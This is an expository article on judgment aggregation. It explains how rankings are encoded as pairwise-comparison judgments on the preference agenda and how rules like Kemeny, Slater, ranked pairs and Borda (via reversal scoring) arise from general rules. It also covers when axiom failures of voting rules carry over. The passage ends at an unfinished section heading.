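# The preference agenda in judgment aggregation and the axioms that fail on it

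## Judgment aggregation and the preference agenda

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can combine its members' yes-or-no judgments on connected propositions into one collective set of judgments. Courts, committees, expert panels and electorates all face this problem. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, traces much of the current interest to legal scholars' work on courts with several judges. Economists, philosophers, political scientists and computer scientists now work on it too.

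Judgment aggregation is hard because propositions can be logically connected. If they are unrelated, a group can vote on each one and accept whatever wins a majority. But if accepting some propositions commits a person to accepting or rejecting others, majority votes on each one can produce a combination that no consistent person could hold.

Combining rankings is the oldest instance of judgment aggregation. A voter who ranks three candidates has in effect answered three yes-or-no questions, one for each pair. These answers must be consistent, so someone who puts a above b and b above c must also put a above c. In the 18th century the Marquis de Condorcet noticed that the answers of majorities can be inconsistent. The preference agenda is the set of all such pairwise questions about a list of alternatives. By treating a ranking as a set of judgments, theorists can study elections with the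 same concepts they use for verdicts and budgets.

Researchers can use the preference agenda to test axioms, which are conditions that a reasonable aggregation method might have to meet. One such axiom requires the group to accept whatever every member accepts. Some axioms fail on the preference agenda even for methods that look sensible, but some methods behave better on this agenda than on others. Exact definitions are needed to tell these two situations apart.

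### Agendas, judgment sets and constraints

*The problem of constrained judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2009) gives the example of a cabinet that has to decide whether to raise spending on education, healthcare and defence, when the budget has room for at most two of the three increases. Let e, h and d be the propositions that spending on education, healthcare and defence, respectively, should go up.

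The *agenda* is the finite set of propositions the group must judge, together with their negations. Here it has six members: e, not-e, h, not-h, d and not-d. A proposition and its negation form an *issue*, so the cabinet faces three issues. This definition has been stable for two decades, and *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (2026), a paper on a different philosophical problem, still starts from it.

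A *judgment set* contains the propositions that a person or a group accepts. It is complete if it contains one member of every issue, and consistent if its members can all be true at once. A judgment set with both properties is *rational*.

Accepting e, h and d together is logically consistent, but the budget rules it out. Dietrich and List therefore add a *constraint*, here "not all of e, h and d", and count a judgment set as consistent relative to the constraint if it is logically consistent with it. There are eight ways to answer three yes-or-no questions, and the constraint excludes one, leaving seven rational judgment sets.

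One could build the constraint into the logic and get the same theorems, but Dietrich and List prefer to keep it explicit. They argue that accepting both e and not-e is a different and perhaps worse mistake than overspending, and that people often disagree about the right constraint, so it helps to be able to change it without changing the agenda.

The set {e, h, d} is inconsistent relative to the budget constraint, but the cabinet can afford any two of the three increases. An inconsistent set that becomes consistent when any one member is removed is called a *minimal inconsistent set*. On this agenda and most others, each proposition also forms a minimal inconsistent set with its own negation. The larger sets show how different issues depend on each other.

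A *profile* is the list of all voters' judgment sets. With three ministers it might be {e, h, not-d}, {e, not-h, d} and {not-e, h, d}. An *aggregation rule* assigns a collective result to every profile. Majority voting on each issue is the obvious candidate, but on this profile it accepts all three increases, each by two votes to one, and that is the only combination the budget excludes. Legal scholars know a close relative of this failure as the doctrinal paradox. Definitions differ on what a rule may return. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties* (Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues, 2018) lets a rule return several judgment sets when they tie, but requires every one of them to be rational. By this definition, majority voting on each issue is not a rule for the cabinet's agenda, because its result on this profile is not rational.

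### From a ranking to a judgment set and back

Now replace the three budget items with three alternatives a, b and c, and write aPb for "a is better than b". Dietrich (2011), in *Scoring rules for judgment aggregation*, defines the preference agenda in a particularly compact way. It contains xPy for every two distinct alternatives x and y, and the negation of xPy is simply yPx. For three alternatives the agenda is

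{aPb, bPa, bPc, cPb, aPc, cPa}

with one issue for each of the pairs a–b, b–c and a–c. Because the negation is the reversed comparison, a voter who rejects aPb has thereby accepted bPa. There is no way to express indifference.

The constraint that turns these comparisons into rankings is *transitivity*: if xPy and yPz, then xPz. Written out for three alternatives, it consists of six conditions:

- if aPb and bPc, then aPc
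- if bPc and cPa, then bPa
- if cPa and aPb, then cPb
- if aPc and cPb, then aPb
- if cPb and bPa, then cPa
- if bPa and aPc, then bPc

This list is repetitive. The first condition excludes the combination aPb, bPc, cPa, since cPa is the negation of aPc, and the second and third exclude the same combination. The last three all exclude the opposite one, aPc, cPb, bPa. Grandi (2012), in *Binary Aggregation with Integrity Constraints*, therefore reduces transitivity for three alternatives to two clauses: at least one of bPa, cPb and aPc must hold, and at least one of aPb, bPc and cPa must hold.

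Each ranking corresponds to exactly one rational judgment set, and vice versa. For example, the ranking abc, with a first and c last, has the judgment set {aPb, bPc, aPc}. We can recover the ranking from this set by counting how many comparisons each alternative wins, since a wins two, b wins one and c wins none. This works for any number of alternatives, because in a ranking of k alternatives the top one wins k − 1 comparisons, the next one k − 2, and so on down to zero.

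All eight ways of answering the three questions look like this:

| a or b? | b or c? | a or c? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| aPb | bPc | aPc | abc |
| aPb | cPb | aPc | acb |
| aPb | cPb | cPa | cab |
| bPa | bPc | aPc | bac |
| bPa | bPc | cPa | bca |
| bPa | cPb | cPa | cba |
| aPb | bPc | cPa | cycle |
| bPa | cPb | aPc | cycle |

Six of the eight are rational. In the other two each alternative wins exactly one comparison, so there is no top and no bottom.

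As the number of alternatives grows, rankings become a small minority of the possible combinations of answers. With k alternatives there are k(k − 1)/2 issues, and so $2^{k(k-1)/2}$ ways to answer them all, but only k! of these are rankings.

| Alternatives | Issues | Ways to answer every issue | Rational judgment sets | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
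| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | about 12% |

The comparisons in a ranking are highly redundant, which also explains why so few combinations of judgments are consistent. With four alternatives, accepting aPb, bPc and cPd settles all six issues. In general, the k − 1 comparisons between neighbours in a ranking of k alternatives determine the rest.

Instead of transitivity, one can require only that some alternative beats all the others, which may be enough if the group needs to fill just one post. Lang and colleagues study this *winner constraint* alongside transitivity. For three alternatives, the two constraints admit the same six judgment sets, because once there is a winner, the single remaining comparison cannot create a cycle. For four, the winner constraint admits 32 of the 64 combinations, which are the 24 rankings plus eight in which one alternative beats the other three and those three form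 a cycle.

### Cycles are the only inconsistencies

The problem on the cabinet's agenda came entirely from one minimal inconsistent set, {e, h, d}. The preference agenda with the transitivity constraint has more such sets. Apart from pairs of a proposition and its negation, they are exactly the cycles, meaning sets such as {aPb, bPc, cPa} in which following the comparisons from better to worse leads back to the start.

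A set of comparisons is inconsistent only if it contains a cycle or a pair xPy, yPx. If it contains neither, some alternative has nothing above it. Otherwise we could keep moving from each alternative to a better one, and with finitely many alternatives we would eventually return to one we had already visited, which would make a cycle. We can put that top alternative first, remove it, and repeat with the rest. The resulting ranking agrees with every comparison in the set, so the set is consistent.

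Each cycle is also minimal, because removing any one link from a cycle of any length leaves a chain, which ranks the alternatives in it. Removing cPa from {aPb, bPc, cPa} leaves the ranking abc, removing aPb leaves bca, and removing bPc leaves cab. Three alternatives have two cycles, and four have fourteen (eight of length three and six of length four).

If a complete judgment set contains a cycle, it contains a cycle of length three. Suppose a group accepts aPb, bPc, cPd and dPa. It must also decide between a and c. If it accepts cPa, then a, b and c form a cycle; if it accepts aPc, then a, c and d do. So a complete set of comparisons is a ranking if no three alternatives form a cycle. This test can fail for incomplete sets. For example, {aPb, bPc, cPd, dPa} contains no cycle of length three but is still inconsistent.

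### Which comparisons a voter can reverse

Suppose a voter with the ranking abc changes their mind about only one pair. If the pair is a and b, the new judgment set is {bPa, bPc, aPc}, which is the ranking bac. If it is b and c, the result is acb. But if it is a and c, the new set is {aPb, bPc, cPa}, which is a cycle. To rank c above a, the voter must also reverse at least one of the other two comparisons. Reversing just one gives cab or bca, each of which differs from abc on two issues.

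A voter can reverse one comparison alone only if the two alternatives are adjacent in the ranking. For all other pairs, Dietrich's paper on scoring rules gives the exact number of comparisons that must be reversed. To reverse xPy, the voter moves y up one place at a time until it passes x. Each step reverses only the comparison between y and the alternative it overtakes, so the number of reversals equals the number of places y moves up, which is one if x and y are adjacent, two if one alternative stands between them, and so on.

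No other way of putting y above x takes fewer reversals. For every alternative z between x and y, the voter accepts both xPz and zPy. If the voter now accepts yPx and keeps both of these, x, z and y form a cycle. So the voter must reverse at least one of the two for each z, in addition to reversing xPy. In the ranking abcd, for example, putting d above a takes three reversals. The voter can move d to the top (dabc), move a to the bottom (bcda), or move both part of the way (bdac).

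In a ranking of three alternatives, only two of the three comparisons can therefore be reversed on their own. With four alternatives it is three of six, and with five it is four of ten. This matters for monotonicity, the idea that extra support for a proposition should never hurt it. Some versions of that axiom concern a voter who switches on a single proposition and keeps every other judgment, and on the preference agenda this is possible only when the proposition compares two alternatives that are adjacent in the voter's ranking.

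The *Hamming distance* between two voters' judgment sets is the number of issues on which they disagree. For rankings, this is the number of pairs of alternatives that the two voters order differently, which equals the smallest number of swaps of adjacent alternatives that turns one ranking into the other. The distance is one between abc and bac, and three between abc and its reverse, cba, which is the maximum for three alternatives.

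### Strict and weak rankings

The discussion so far has assumed that voters never regard two alternatives as equally good. Allowing ties requires a different agenda, the weak preference agenda, which uses propositions xRy, "x is at least as good as y". A voter who finds x and y equally good accepts both xRy and yRx, so yRx is not the negation of xRy. *Aggregation theory and the relevance of some issues to others* (Dietrich 2015) presents both versions of the preference agenda.

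Each pair of alternatives now gives two issues instead of one, which doubles the agenda. With three alternatives, it has twelve propositions in six issues. Of the 64 ways to decide the six issues, 13 are weak rankings: six without ties, six in which two alternatives tie, and one in which all three tie.

Weak rankings are connected, meaning that for any two alternatives, at least one is at least as good as the other. A voter who rejects xRy ("x is at least as good as y") must therefore accept yRx, and these two judgments together mean that the voter strictly prefers y to x.

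This differs from having no opinion. A voter who has never compared x with y accepts neither xRy nor its negation, so the voter's judgment set is incomplete on that issue. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) distinguish in general between merely failing to accept a proposition, which is making no judgment about it, and judging against it, which requires accepting its negation.

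A third reading keeps the strict comparison P but weakens the constraint. Dietrich and List, in their paper on constraints, consider relations that only have to be free of cycles. Rejecting xPz then no longer commits anyone to zPx, so the set {xPy, yPz, not-xPz} is consistent. The set would be inconsistent if the comparisons had to form a strict ranking, because not-xPz would then amount to zPx and close a cycle.

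With weak rankings, a voter's opinion on one pair of alternatives is spread over two issues, so a condition that applies to each issue separately no longer applies to each pair separately. Dokow and Holzman (2010) therefore obtain Arrow's impossibility theorem only for strict preferences. A later paper of theirs allows abstentions to obtain the version with ties. Most work on particular aggregation rules, including that of Lang and colleagues, uses strict rankings.

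### Where the encoding came from

List and Pettit introduced the encoding while comparing their impossibility theorem for judgments with Arrow's theorem for preferences. They first wrote a weak ranking as a set of "ranking judgments" in predicate logic, with reflexivity, transitivity and connectedness as further propositions that every voter accepts. For their formal result they switched to strict rankings and let yPx be the negation of xPy. Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, moved the rationality conditions from the agenda into the logic, so that voters judge only the comparisons. They credit Condorcet, and later the French mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud, with informally thinking about preferences in this way.

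Some work still uses the older arrangement. The handbook chapter *Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss 2016), for example, includes the transitivity conditions in the agenda as propositions, along with the conditions that aPb holds exactly when bPa does not. This gives fifteen issues for three alternatives instead of three, but requires only propositional logic and no background constraint. However, voters could in principle reject transitivity, so Endriss has to consider profiles in which they all accept it to reproduce the behaviour of rankings. The compact version is better for studying how axioms fare on rankings, because every rational judgment set in it is just a ranking.

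Dietrich and List used the encoding to argue that preference aggregation is a special case of judgment aggregation, in which the agenda consists of pairwise comparisons. Others had asked whether judgment aggregation was merely a restatement of preference aggregation. A preference may be closer to a desire than to a belief that something is better, but Dietrich and List reply that the formal model does not depend on which reading is used. A voter's judgment set can also be read as the comparisons the voter wants to see in the group's ranking, without changing the mathematics. A more serious limit is that the encoding captures only the order of the alternatives, so it excludes theories that also use the strength of preferences or compare welfare between people.

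Translating judgment aggregation into preference aggregation is harder. List and Pettit considered treating each complete judgment set as one alternative and asking voters to rank those. In the cabinet example there would be seven alternatives, one for each budget decision that respects the constraint. But a minister's judgments identify only that minister's favourite, not how the minister would rank the other six. Any rule for ranking those, such as Hamming distance from the favourite, adds an assumption that the judgments do not contain. Dietrich and List suspected that a useful translation of this kind would be hard to find, though they did not prove that none exists.

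The original encoding has also been used beyond rankings. Kretz and Puppe (2025), in *Arrovian Independence and the Aggregation of Choice Functions*, apply it to people's choices from menus. For each menu and each alternative on it, the issue is whether one may choose that alternative from that menu. What the group can achieve depends heavily on how much consistency is required between choices from different menus.

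## How voting rules and their known failures carry over to judgment aggregation

A judgment aggregation rule has to work on every agenda, including the preference agenda. On that agenda it takes a list of rankings and returns one or more rankings for the group, so it is a voting rule, often one that voting theorists have studied for decades. They already know many of these rules' failures, and with one proviso, each failure also counts against the general rule. Good behaviour on rankings is much weaker evidence that the general rule behaves well on other agendas.

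### Seven voters and a cycle

Suppose seven voters rank three alternatives. Three have the ranking abc, two have bca and two have cab. The *support* of a proposition is the number of voters who accept it.

| Issue | Support for each side |
|---|---|
| a or b | aPb 5, bPa 2 |
| b or c | bPc 5, cPb 2 |
| a or c | cPa 4, aPc 3 |

The *majority set* contains the propositions that more than half of the voters accept. Here it is {aPb, bPc, cPa}, which is a cycle, so any rule that returns a ranking must overrule at least one majority. The rules differ in how they penalize overruling a majority.

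The *Condorcet set rule* returns every rational judgment set that contains a maximal consistent part of the majority set. A consistent part is maximal if adding any other majority proposition would make it inconsistent. In a majority cycle over three alternatives, any two of the comparisons form such a part. Keeping aPb and bPc gives abc, keeping bPc and cPa gives bca, and keeping cPa and aPb gives cab, so the rule returns all three rankings.

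The *Slater rule* returns the rational judgment sets that agree with the majority set on the most issues. The rankings abc, bca and cab each agree with it on two issues and the other three rankings on only one, so the rule again returns abc, bca and cab. Neither rule accounts for the majority for cPa being smaller than the other two.

The *median rule* adds up the support for all the propositions in a judgment set and returns the sets with the highest total. The ranking abc gets 5 + 5 + 3 = 13, while bca and cab get 11 each and the rest get less, so the rule returns only abc. Equivalently, it returns the judgment sets with the smallest total Hamming distance to the voters' judgment sets.

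The *ranked agenda rule* goes through the propositions from the most supported to the least, and accepts each one unless it would be inconsistent with those already accepted. In our profile the rule accepts aPb and bPc, skips cPa because it would close the cycle, and then accepts aPc, which gives abc. When propositions tie, the order in which they are considered can change the result, and the rule returns every result that some order produces. A refinement, *leximax*, maximises the number of accepted propositions at the highest level of support, then at the next level, and so on. It also returns abc here.

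The last two rules in this group change the profile instead of the majority set. The *Young rule* removes as few voters as possible until the majority set is consistent, and returns the rational judgment sets that extend it. Removing one voter is enough here, as long as that voter is one of the four who accept cPa. The remaining six split three to three on a and c, so the majority set becomes {aPb, bPc}, which only abc extends. Removing one of the abc voters would not help, because each link of the cycle would still have four votes out of six.

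The *minimal profile change rule* keeps all the voters but reverses as few individual judgments as possible until the majority set is consistent. Each voter's new judgment set must still be rational. All four voters who accept cPa rank c immediately above a, so any one of them can reverse that judgment without changing any other. A bca voter, for example, would become a bac voter. Then aPc has four votes and the majority set is the ranking abc. Overturning aPb or bPc would take two reversals, so abc is the only result.

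Lang and colleagues compared these rules on all agendas. The Condorcet set rule returns every judgment set that the Slater, median or ranked agenda rule returns, but the Young and minimal profile change rules can return judgment sets that it does not. Among the rules that return only abc here, leximax always returns a subset of what the ranked agenda rule returns. For any other two of these rules, there are profiles on which neither result contains the other.

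### Reversal scoring and the Borda rule

The Borda rule, one of the best-known ways to combine rankings, is missing from this list. Each voter gives an alternative one point for every alternative they rank below it, and the group ranks the alternatives by total points. In the seven-voter profile, a gets 8 points, b gets 7 and c gets 6. But a general agenda has no alternatives to give points to, and for years theorists had no agreed way to extend the rule.

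Dietrich gave the points to propositions. In a *scoring rule* for judgment aggregation, every voter's judgment set J assigns a score $s_J(p)$ to each proposition p, and the group accepts the rational judgment set whose propositions have the highest total score. If a proposition scores 1 when the voter accepts it and 0 otherwise, this is the median rule. In *reversal scoring*, a proposition scores the smallest number of judgments that the voter would have to change in order to reject it:

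$$s_J(p) = \min\{\, d(J, J') : J' \text{ is rational and } p \notin J' \,\}$$

Here d is the Hamming distance. A proposition scores 0 if the voter already rejects it, 1 if the voter could consistently reject it without changing any other judgment, and more if rejecting it would require changing other judgments too.

Dietrich illustrates this with a court of three judges. They must decide whether a defendant broke a contract (p), whether the contract was valid (q) and whether the defendant is liable (r). Under the law, the defendant is liable exactly when p and q are both true. One judge accepts all three propositions, another accepts only p, and the third accepts only q. Majorities accept p and q but reject r, which is inconsistent. The median rule returns a tie among the three judges' judgment sets.

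Under reversal scoring, the judge who accepts only p gives it a score of 1, because this judge could reject p without changing any other judgment. The same judge's rejection of q scores 2, because accepting q would force the judge to accept r as well. In total, the two judgment sets that accept exactly one of p and q tie for first with 9 points each, and the set that finds the defendant liable gets 8. The defendant is not liable under either of the tied sets.

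On the preference agenda, if a voter ranks x above y, putting y above x takes as many reversals as the difference in their ranks, so xPy scores that difference. Otherwise, xPy scores 0. A voter who ranks a first, b second and c third gives 1 to aPb, 1 to bPc and 2 to aPc.

To see why this produces the Borda rule, write S(xPy) for the total score of xPy over all voters and B(x) for the Borda points of x. A voter who ranks x exactly d places above y adds d to S(xPy) and nothing to S(yPx). The same voter gives x exactly d more Borda points than y. Adding up over all voters gives

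$$S(xPy) - S(yPx) = B(x) - B(y)$$

If we swap two neighbours in a possible group ranking, so that x moves from just below y to just above it, only one comparison changes, and the total score changes by B(x) − B(y). The swap raises the score if x has more Borda points than y. A ranking with the highest score therefore never places an alternative directly below one with fewer points, so it lists the alternatives in descending order of Borda points. When two alternatives tie on points, the rule returns rankings with either one first.

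In the seven-voter profile, the total scores are 5 for aPb, 5 for bPc and 6 for aPc, against 4 for each of the opposite comparisons. The ranking abc wins with 16 points:

| Ranking | Majority comparisons kept | Total support (median rule) | Total reversal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 2 | 13 | 16 |
| acb | 1 | 10 | 15 |
| bac | 1 | 10 | 15 |
| bca | 2 | 11 | 13 |
| cab | 2 | 11 | 13 |
| cba | 1 | 8 | 12 |

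The runners-up by total support are the other two rankings that agree with two of the majority comparisons, while the runners-up by reversal score are the two rankings that swap two neighbouring alternatives in abc. Reversal scoring gives a lot of weight to comparisons between alternatives that voters place far apart, and the three abc voters put a two places above c.

This weighting can override a majority even when there is no cycle. In an example from *Aggregation of binary evaluations* (Duddy, Piggins and Zwicker 2015), three voters have the ranking abc and two have bca. The majority set is {aPb, bPc, aPc}, which is the ranking abc. But b has 7 Borda points, a has 6 and c has 2, so the Borda rule and reversal scoring return bac. Every other rule defined above returns abc.

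Dietrich found two more general rules that, like reversal scoring, become the Borda rule on rankings. Both count the ways in which a voter's judgments entail a proposition. One, disjoint-entailment scoring, counts how many non-overlapping sets of the voter's judgments entail the proposition. If a voter ranks x above y, then {xPy} is one such set, and each alternative z between them adds another, {xPz, zPy}. The count is again the difference in rank between x and y. On other agendas, the scorings can give different results.

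Duddy and colleagues use a different method for three alternatives, the *mean rule*. It counts the support for aPb, bPc and cPa, accepts the propositions whose support is above the mean of the three numbers, and rejects those below it. In the seven-voter profile the numbers are 5, 5 and 4, with a mean of about 4.7, so the group accepts aPb and bPc and rejects cPa. With three alternatives, the mean rule always gives the Borda result. The rule depends on there being exactly two irrational ways to answer all the questions, with no proposition in common. This isn't true with four or more alternatives, so the mean rule cannot replace reversal scoring as a general method.

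### Voting rules recovered under two constraints

Lang and Slavkovik, in *Judgment Aggregation Rules and Voting Rules*, work out which voting rules the other general rules become. They translate rankings into judgment sets, apply the general rule, and collect the top alternative of every judgment set it returns. They do this twice, first requiring the group's judgments to satisfy the transitivity constraint and then only the weaker winner constraint.

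| General rule | Voting rule with the transitivity constraint | Voting rule with the winner constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet set rule | Top cycle | The Condorcet winner, or all alternatives if there is none |
| Slater rule | Slater | Copeland |
| Median rule | Kemeny | Smallest total margin of defeat |
| Ranked agenda rule | Ranked pairs | Maximin |
| Young rule | No established voting rule | Young |

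A *Condorcet winner* is an alternative that beats every other alternative in a pairwise majority vote. The *top cycle* is the smallest set of alternatives whose members each beat every alternative outside the set. The *Copeland rule* picks the alternative with the most pairwise victories, and *maximin* picks the one whose worst pairwise result is the least bad. The *Young voting rule* picks the alternative that can be made unbeaten by removing the fewest voters.

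The Slater, Kemeny and ranked pairs entries follow almost directly from the definitions. The right-hand column is less obvious, but most of it has a common explanation. To make x the winner, the group must overrule every majority against x and no others, so only x's defeats count against it. The Slater rule minimizes the number of defeats, which gives Copeland. The median rule minimizes the sum of their margins. The ranked agenda rule gives priority to the largest majorities, so it chooses the alternative whose largest defeat is smallest. The Condorcet set rule excludes an alternative only if its set of defeats strictly contains another alternative's. Two alternatives never share a defeat, so if every alternative has lost at least once, none of these sets contains another and every alternative wins.

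The two constraints coincide for three alternatives, so the choice between them makes no difference in the seven-voter example. Lang and Slavkovik use four alternatives to show that the constraints can produce different winners. Suppose that majorities accept aPb, aPc, bPc, bPd, cPd and dPa. All the cycles pass through dPa, so reversing that one comparison gives the ranking abcd. No other ranking agrees with five of the six majorities, so a is the only Slater winner. Under the winner constraint, b also needs only one reversal. Its only defeat is against a, and reversing it puts b above every other alternative, while a, c and d remain in a cycle. Both a and b are therefore Copeland winners. The Condorcet set rule with the transitivity constraint is much less decisive, since it returns five rankings (abcd, bcda, bdac, cdab and dabc) and every alternative comes first in at least one of them.

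Lang and Slavkovik assume an odd number of voters, so that no pairwise vote can end in a tie. The Kemeny and ranked pairs entries do not need this assumption. It matters for the top cycle, Slater and Copeland entries because the majority set leaves out tied issues. With an even number of voters, for example, the Slater rule under the winner constraint becomes a version of the Copeland rule in which a tie counts as much as a victory.

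The Young entry depends on how ties are treated, because removing voters can turn an odd electorate into an even one. The general Young rule stops removing voters once some alternative is unbeaten, even if it ties with others. Lang and Slavkovik define the Young voting rule as requiring outright victories, so they call the rule they recover a weak version of it. Lang and colleagues allow ties in their definition, so they list the recovered rule simply as Young.

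The minimal profile change rule resembles the Dodgson rule, which elects the alternative closest to being a Condorcet winner, but the two do not match exactly under either constraint.

### Separate constraints for voters and outcomes

In the right-hand column of the table, the voters must submit full rankings, but the group's judgments only need to produce a winner. Endriss (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation with Rationality and Feasibility Constraints*, made this difference part of the model. A *rationality constraint* limits what voters may submit, and a *feasibility constraint* limits what the group may decide.

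Endriss's motivating example is a town council with three projects and money for two. The council's decision must stay within the budget, but a councillor judging only which projects have merit need not consider it. Conversely, one might expect every councillor to support at least one project without requiring the final decision to fund any.

To model elections, Endriss has voters submit strict rankings but describes the outcome on the weak preference agenda, whose propositions xRy mean "x is at least as good as y". The feasibility constraint requires one alternative to be strictly better than all the others, and the others to be equally good, so there is exactly one possible outcome for each winning alternative.

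With these two constraints, the median rule becomes the Borda rule. In the seven-voter profile, for example, the outcome "a wins" accepts aRb and aRc, rejects bRa and cRa, and accepts both bRc and cRb, because b and c tie. An abc voter agrees with this outcome on five of the six issues, disagreeing only on cRb. A cab voter agrees on three and a bca voter on one. In general, a voter agrees with the outcome on exactly one of the two propositions about any pair of losers. For the two propositions about the winner and another alternative, the voter agrees on both if they rank the winner higher and on neither if they rank it lower.

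With three alternatives, each voter's agreement with "x wins" is therefore 1 plus twice the number of alternatives the voter ranks below x. The totals are 23 for a, 21 for b and 19 for c. Each total is 7 plus twice the alternative's Borda points. With more alternatives, only the constant changes.

Lang and Slavkovik had also tried the median rule with a winner constraint, but did not get the Borda rule. Their agenda has only strict comparisons, so the group must rank one loser above the other in every pair of losers. The median rule always follows the majority on these pairs, and the amount this adds to the score depends on which alternative wins. They described the result as the Borda score plus a second term and did not recognise it as a known voting rule.

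The rule can be described more simply as choosing the alternative whose defeats have the smallest total margin. If the group could follow every majority, the total support would be fixed, at 5 + 5 + 4 = 14 for the seven voters. Making x the winner replaces each majority that x lost with the opposing minority, so the total falls by the margin of each defeat. Here a loses only to c, by one vote, while b loses to a by three and c loses to b by three. So a wins with a total of 13.

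This agrees with Borda for the seven voters but not for the five in Duddy and colleagues' example. There *a* beats both other alternatives, so Lang and Slavkovik's constraint selects *a*, while Endriss's selects the Borda winner *b*. Endriss (2015), in *A Note on Embedding Voting Rules into Judgment Aggregation*, had already traced the difference to how the losers are treated. If they all tie, the outcome contradicts only those comparisons in a voter's ranking that put another alternative above the winner. A voter who ranks the winner *k*-th has *k* − 1 of these, which is the Borda score counted from the top.

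In the 2015 note, Endriss also considers voters who name only a favourite and regard the remaining alternatives as incomparable. The median rule then becomes plurality voting, which elects the alternative named by the most voters. *Simulating Multiwinner Voting Rules in Judgment Aggregation* (Chingoma, Endriss and de Haan, 2022) extends the method to committees of a fixed size k by requiring k alternatives to stand above the rest. Under this requirement, the median rule elects the k alternatives with the most Borda points.

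In the lecture slides *Embedding Preference Aggregation* (2022), Endriss warns that the proofs of these results cover only odd numbers of voters. This is not a serious limit for Borda, since the count above doesn't refer to a majority and works for any number of voters. Endriss also suggests that judgment aggregation may have so few rules because each one corresponds to several voting rules.

Dietrich accounts for the Borda rule by changing the aggregation rule and keeping a single constraint, whereas Endriss keeps the median rule and changes the possible outcomes. Endriss objects that Dietrich's reversal scoring is too complicated to reflect the Borda rule's simplicity, but grants that scoring can also reproduce rules that give other numbers of points to each place. Endriss's version also explains why a Kemeny ranking is very hard to compute and a Borda winner is easy, although both come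 from the median rule. With ten alternatives, the median rule compares 3,628,800 rankings to find a Kemeny ranking but only ten outcomes to find a Borda winner.

Reversal scoring is more useful than Endriss's construction for testing axioms. It is a new rule that applies to every agenda with a single constraint, so we can test whether it keeps the good properties of the Borda rule beyond the preference agenda. Endriss's construction describes what the median rule does when voters and outcomes follow different constraints.

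### When a failure carries over

An axiom in judgment aggregation usually covers all agendas. When Lang and colleagues call a rule monotonic, for instance, they mean that it behaves monotonically on every agenda and every profile. One bad profile on one agenda is therefore enough to refute the claim, and the preference agenda is a good place to look for one, because voting theorists have been collecting bad profiles for a long time. The argument has four steps:

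1. On the preference agenda, the general rule coincides with a known voting rule.
2. That voting rule violates some voting axiom.
3. The judgment aggregation axiom, restricted to rankings, implies the voting axiom.
4. So the general rule violates the judgment aggregation axiom on the preference agenda, and therefore violates it as a general axiom.

Lang and colleagues use this argument several times. One of their axioms requires a rule to follow the majority set whenever that set is consistent. On rankings, such a rule must put a Condorcet winner first. The five-voter example shows that the Borda rule does not always do so, and reversal scoring therefore violates the general axiom.

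The argument can also use theorems about voting rules. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved that, among ranking rules that treat all alternatives alike and respect Condorcet winners, only the Kemeny rule satisfies an axiom about merging electorates. Lang and colleagues conclude from this that the Condorcet set, Slater, ranked agenda, leximax, Young and minimal profile change rules all violate the general version of the axiom, without constructing a separate counterexample for each.

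The third step is the proviso, without which a voting rule can fail an axiom that the general rule satisfies. Reinforcement, the same axiom about merging, is an example. Suppose that one electorate consists of the five voters above, three with abc and two with bca, and that another has ten voters, four with acb, three with bac and three with cba. The Kemeny ranking is abc for the first and acb for the second, so a wins in both. In the merged electorate of fifteen, b beats both a and c by eight votes to seven, and the Kemeny ranking is bac, so b wins.

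The Kemeny rule violates reinforcement when it is used to elect winners, but the median rule satisfies reinforcement on every agenda. The general axiom applies only when the two groups' results have a complete judgment set in common. Here the groups agree on the winner but not on the ranking, so the axiom requires nothing of the merged group. A failure that concerns only the top alternative does not necessarily carry over to an axiom about whole judgment sets.

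The constraint also has to stay the same throughout the argument. Endriss's construction turns the median rule into the Borda rule, but this doesn't show that the median rule must sometimes ignore a consistent majority. Endriss's feasibility constraint requires all the losers to tie, but with an odd number of voters a majority always prefers one of any two losers to the other. With three or more alternatives, the majority's judgments are therefore never feasible, so an axiom about following them when they are feasible never applies.

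Lang and Slavkovik's winner constraint avoids this problem because every ranking has a top alternative and so satisfies the constraint. A profile of rankings is therefore also a proper profile on the agenda with that constraint. This lets Lang and colleagues show that the general Young rule shares a known flaw of the Young voting rule, whose result can change when every voter is duplicated. The general rule yields the voting rule only under the winner constraint, but the general axiom covers the agenda with that constraint, so a counterexample there is enough.

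### Why success does not carry over

A judgment aggregation rule can violate an axiom that the corresponding voting rule satisfies, because the voting rule shows at most how the general rule behaves on rankings. The Borda rule is monotonic and never ranks y above x when every voter prefers x to y, but reversal scoring, which generalizes it, violates both monotonicity and unanimity on other agendas. Lang and colleagues call these results surprising.

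The usual proofs that the Borda rule respects unanimous preferences depend on the points given to alternatives. If every voter ranks x above y, then every voter gives x more points than y, so x must finish ahead. The same argument works on the preference agenda, where reversal scores are differences between these points. An agenda about contracts or budgets has no alternatives to give points to, only propositions with scores. The scores of a proposition and its negation are then no longer tied to the scores of other propositions in the same way, and a judgment set that rejects a proposition that every voter accepts can score high enough on other propositions to win.

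More generally, a voting rule can be extended to judgment aggregation in more than one way. Lang and Slavkovik point out that one could define a general rule that matches any chosen voting rule on the preference agenda and does something else on all other agendas. Dietrich's scorings are a less artificial example, since several of them give the Borda rule on the preference agenda but different rules on other agendas. We cannot tell from the Borda rule alone which of them satisfies a given axiom on every agenda.

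Lang and Slavkovik think that recovering a well-known voting rule is a first reason to study a general rule, and a hint about the properties it may have. They disagree with those who might find such matches pointless, especially as theorists designed some of the general rules with a particular voting rule in mind. For failures, the match and the third step together amount to a proof.

If a voting rule satisfies an axiom that implies the corresponding judgment aggregation axiom on the preference agenda, any counterexample for the judgment aggregation rule must come from an agenda with a different structure. Lang and colleagues built such agendas for reversal scoring by listing the rational judgment sets directly. Their counterexample to unanimity has 13 issues and four rational judgment sets, and their counterexample to monotonicity has 14 issues and 29 rational judgment sets.

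## Consistency: majority voting on pairwise comparisons

The consistency axiom requires a group's judgment set to be consistent on every profile of rational voters. The Kemeny rule and the other rules defined above satisfy it because they choose only among rational judgment sets. Majority voting on each issue violates it on the preference agenda with three or more alternatives, and on many other agendas. Changing the voting thresholds restores consistency less easily for rankings than for the standard courtroom example, but rankings lead to inconsistent majorities less often under the usual random model.

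### The same table in an election and in a court

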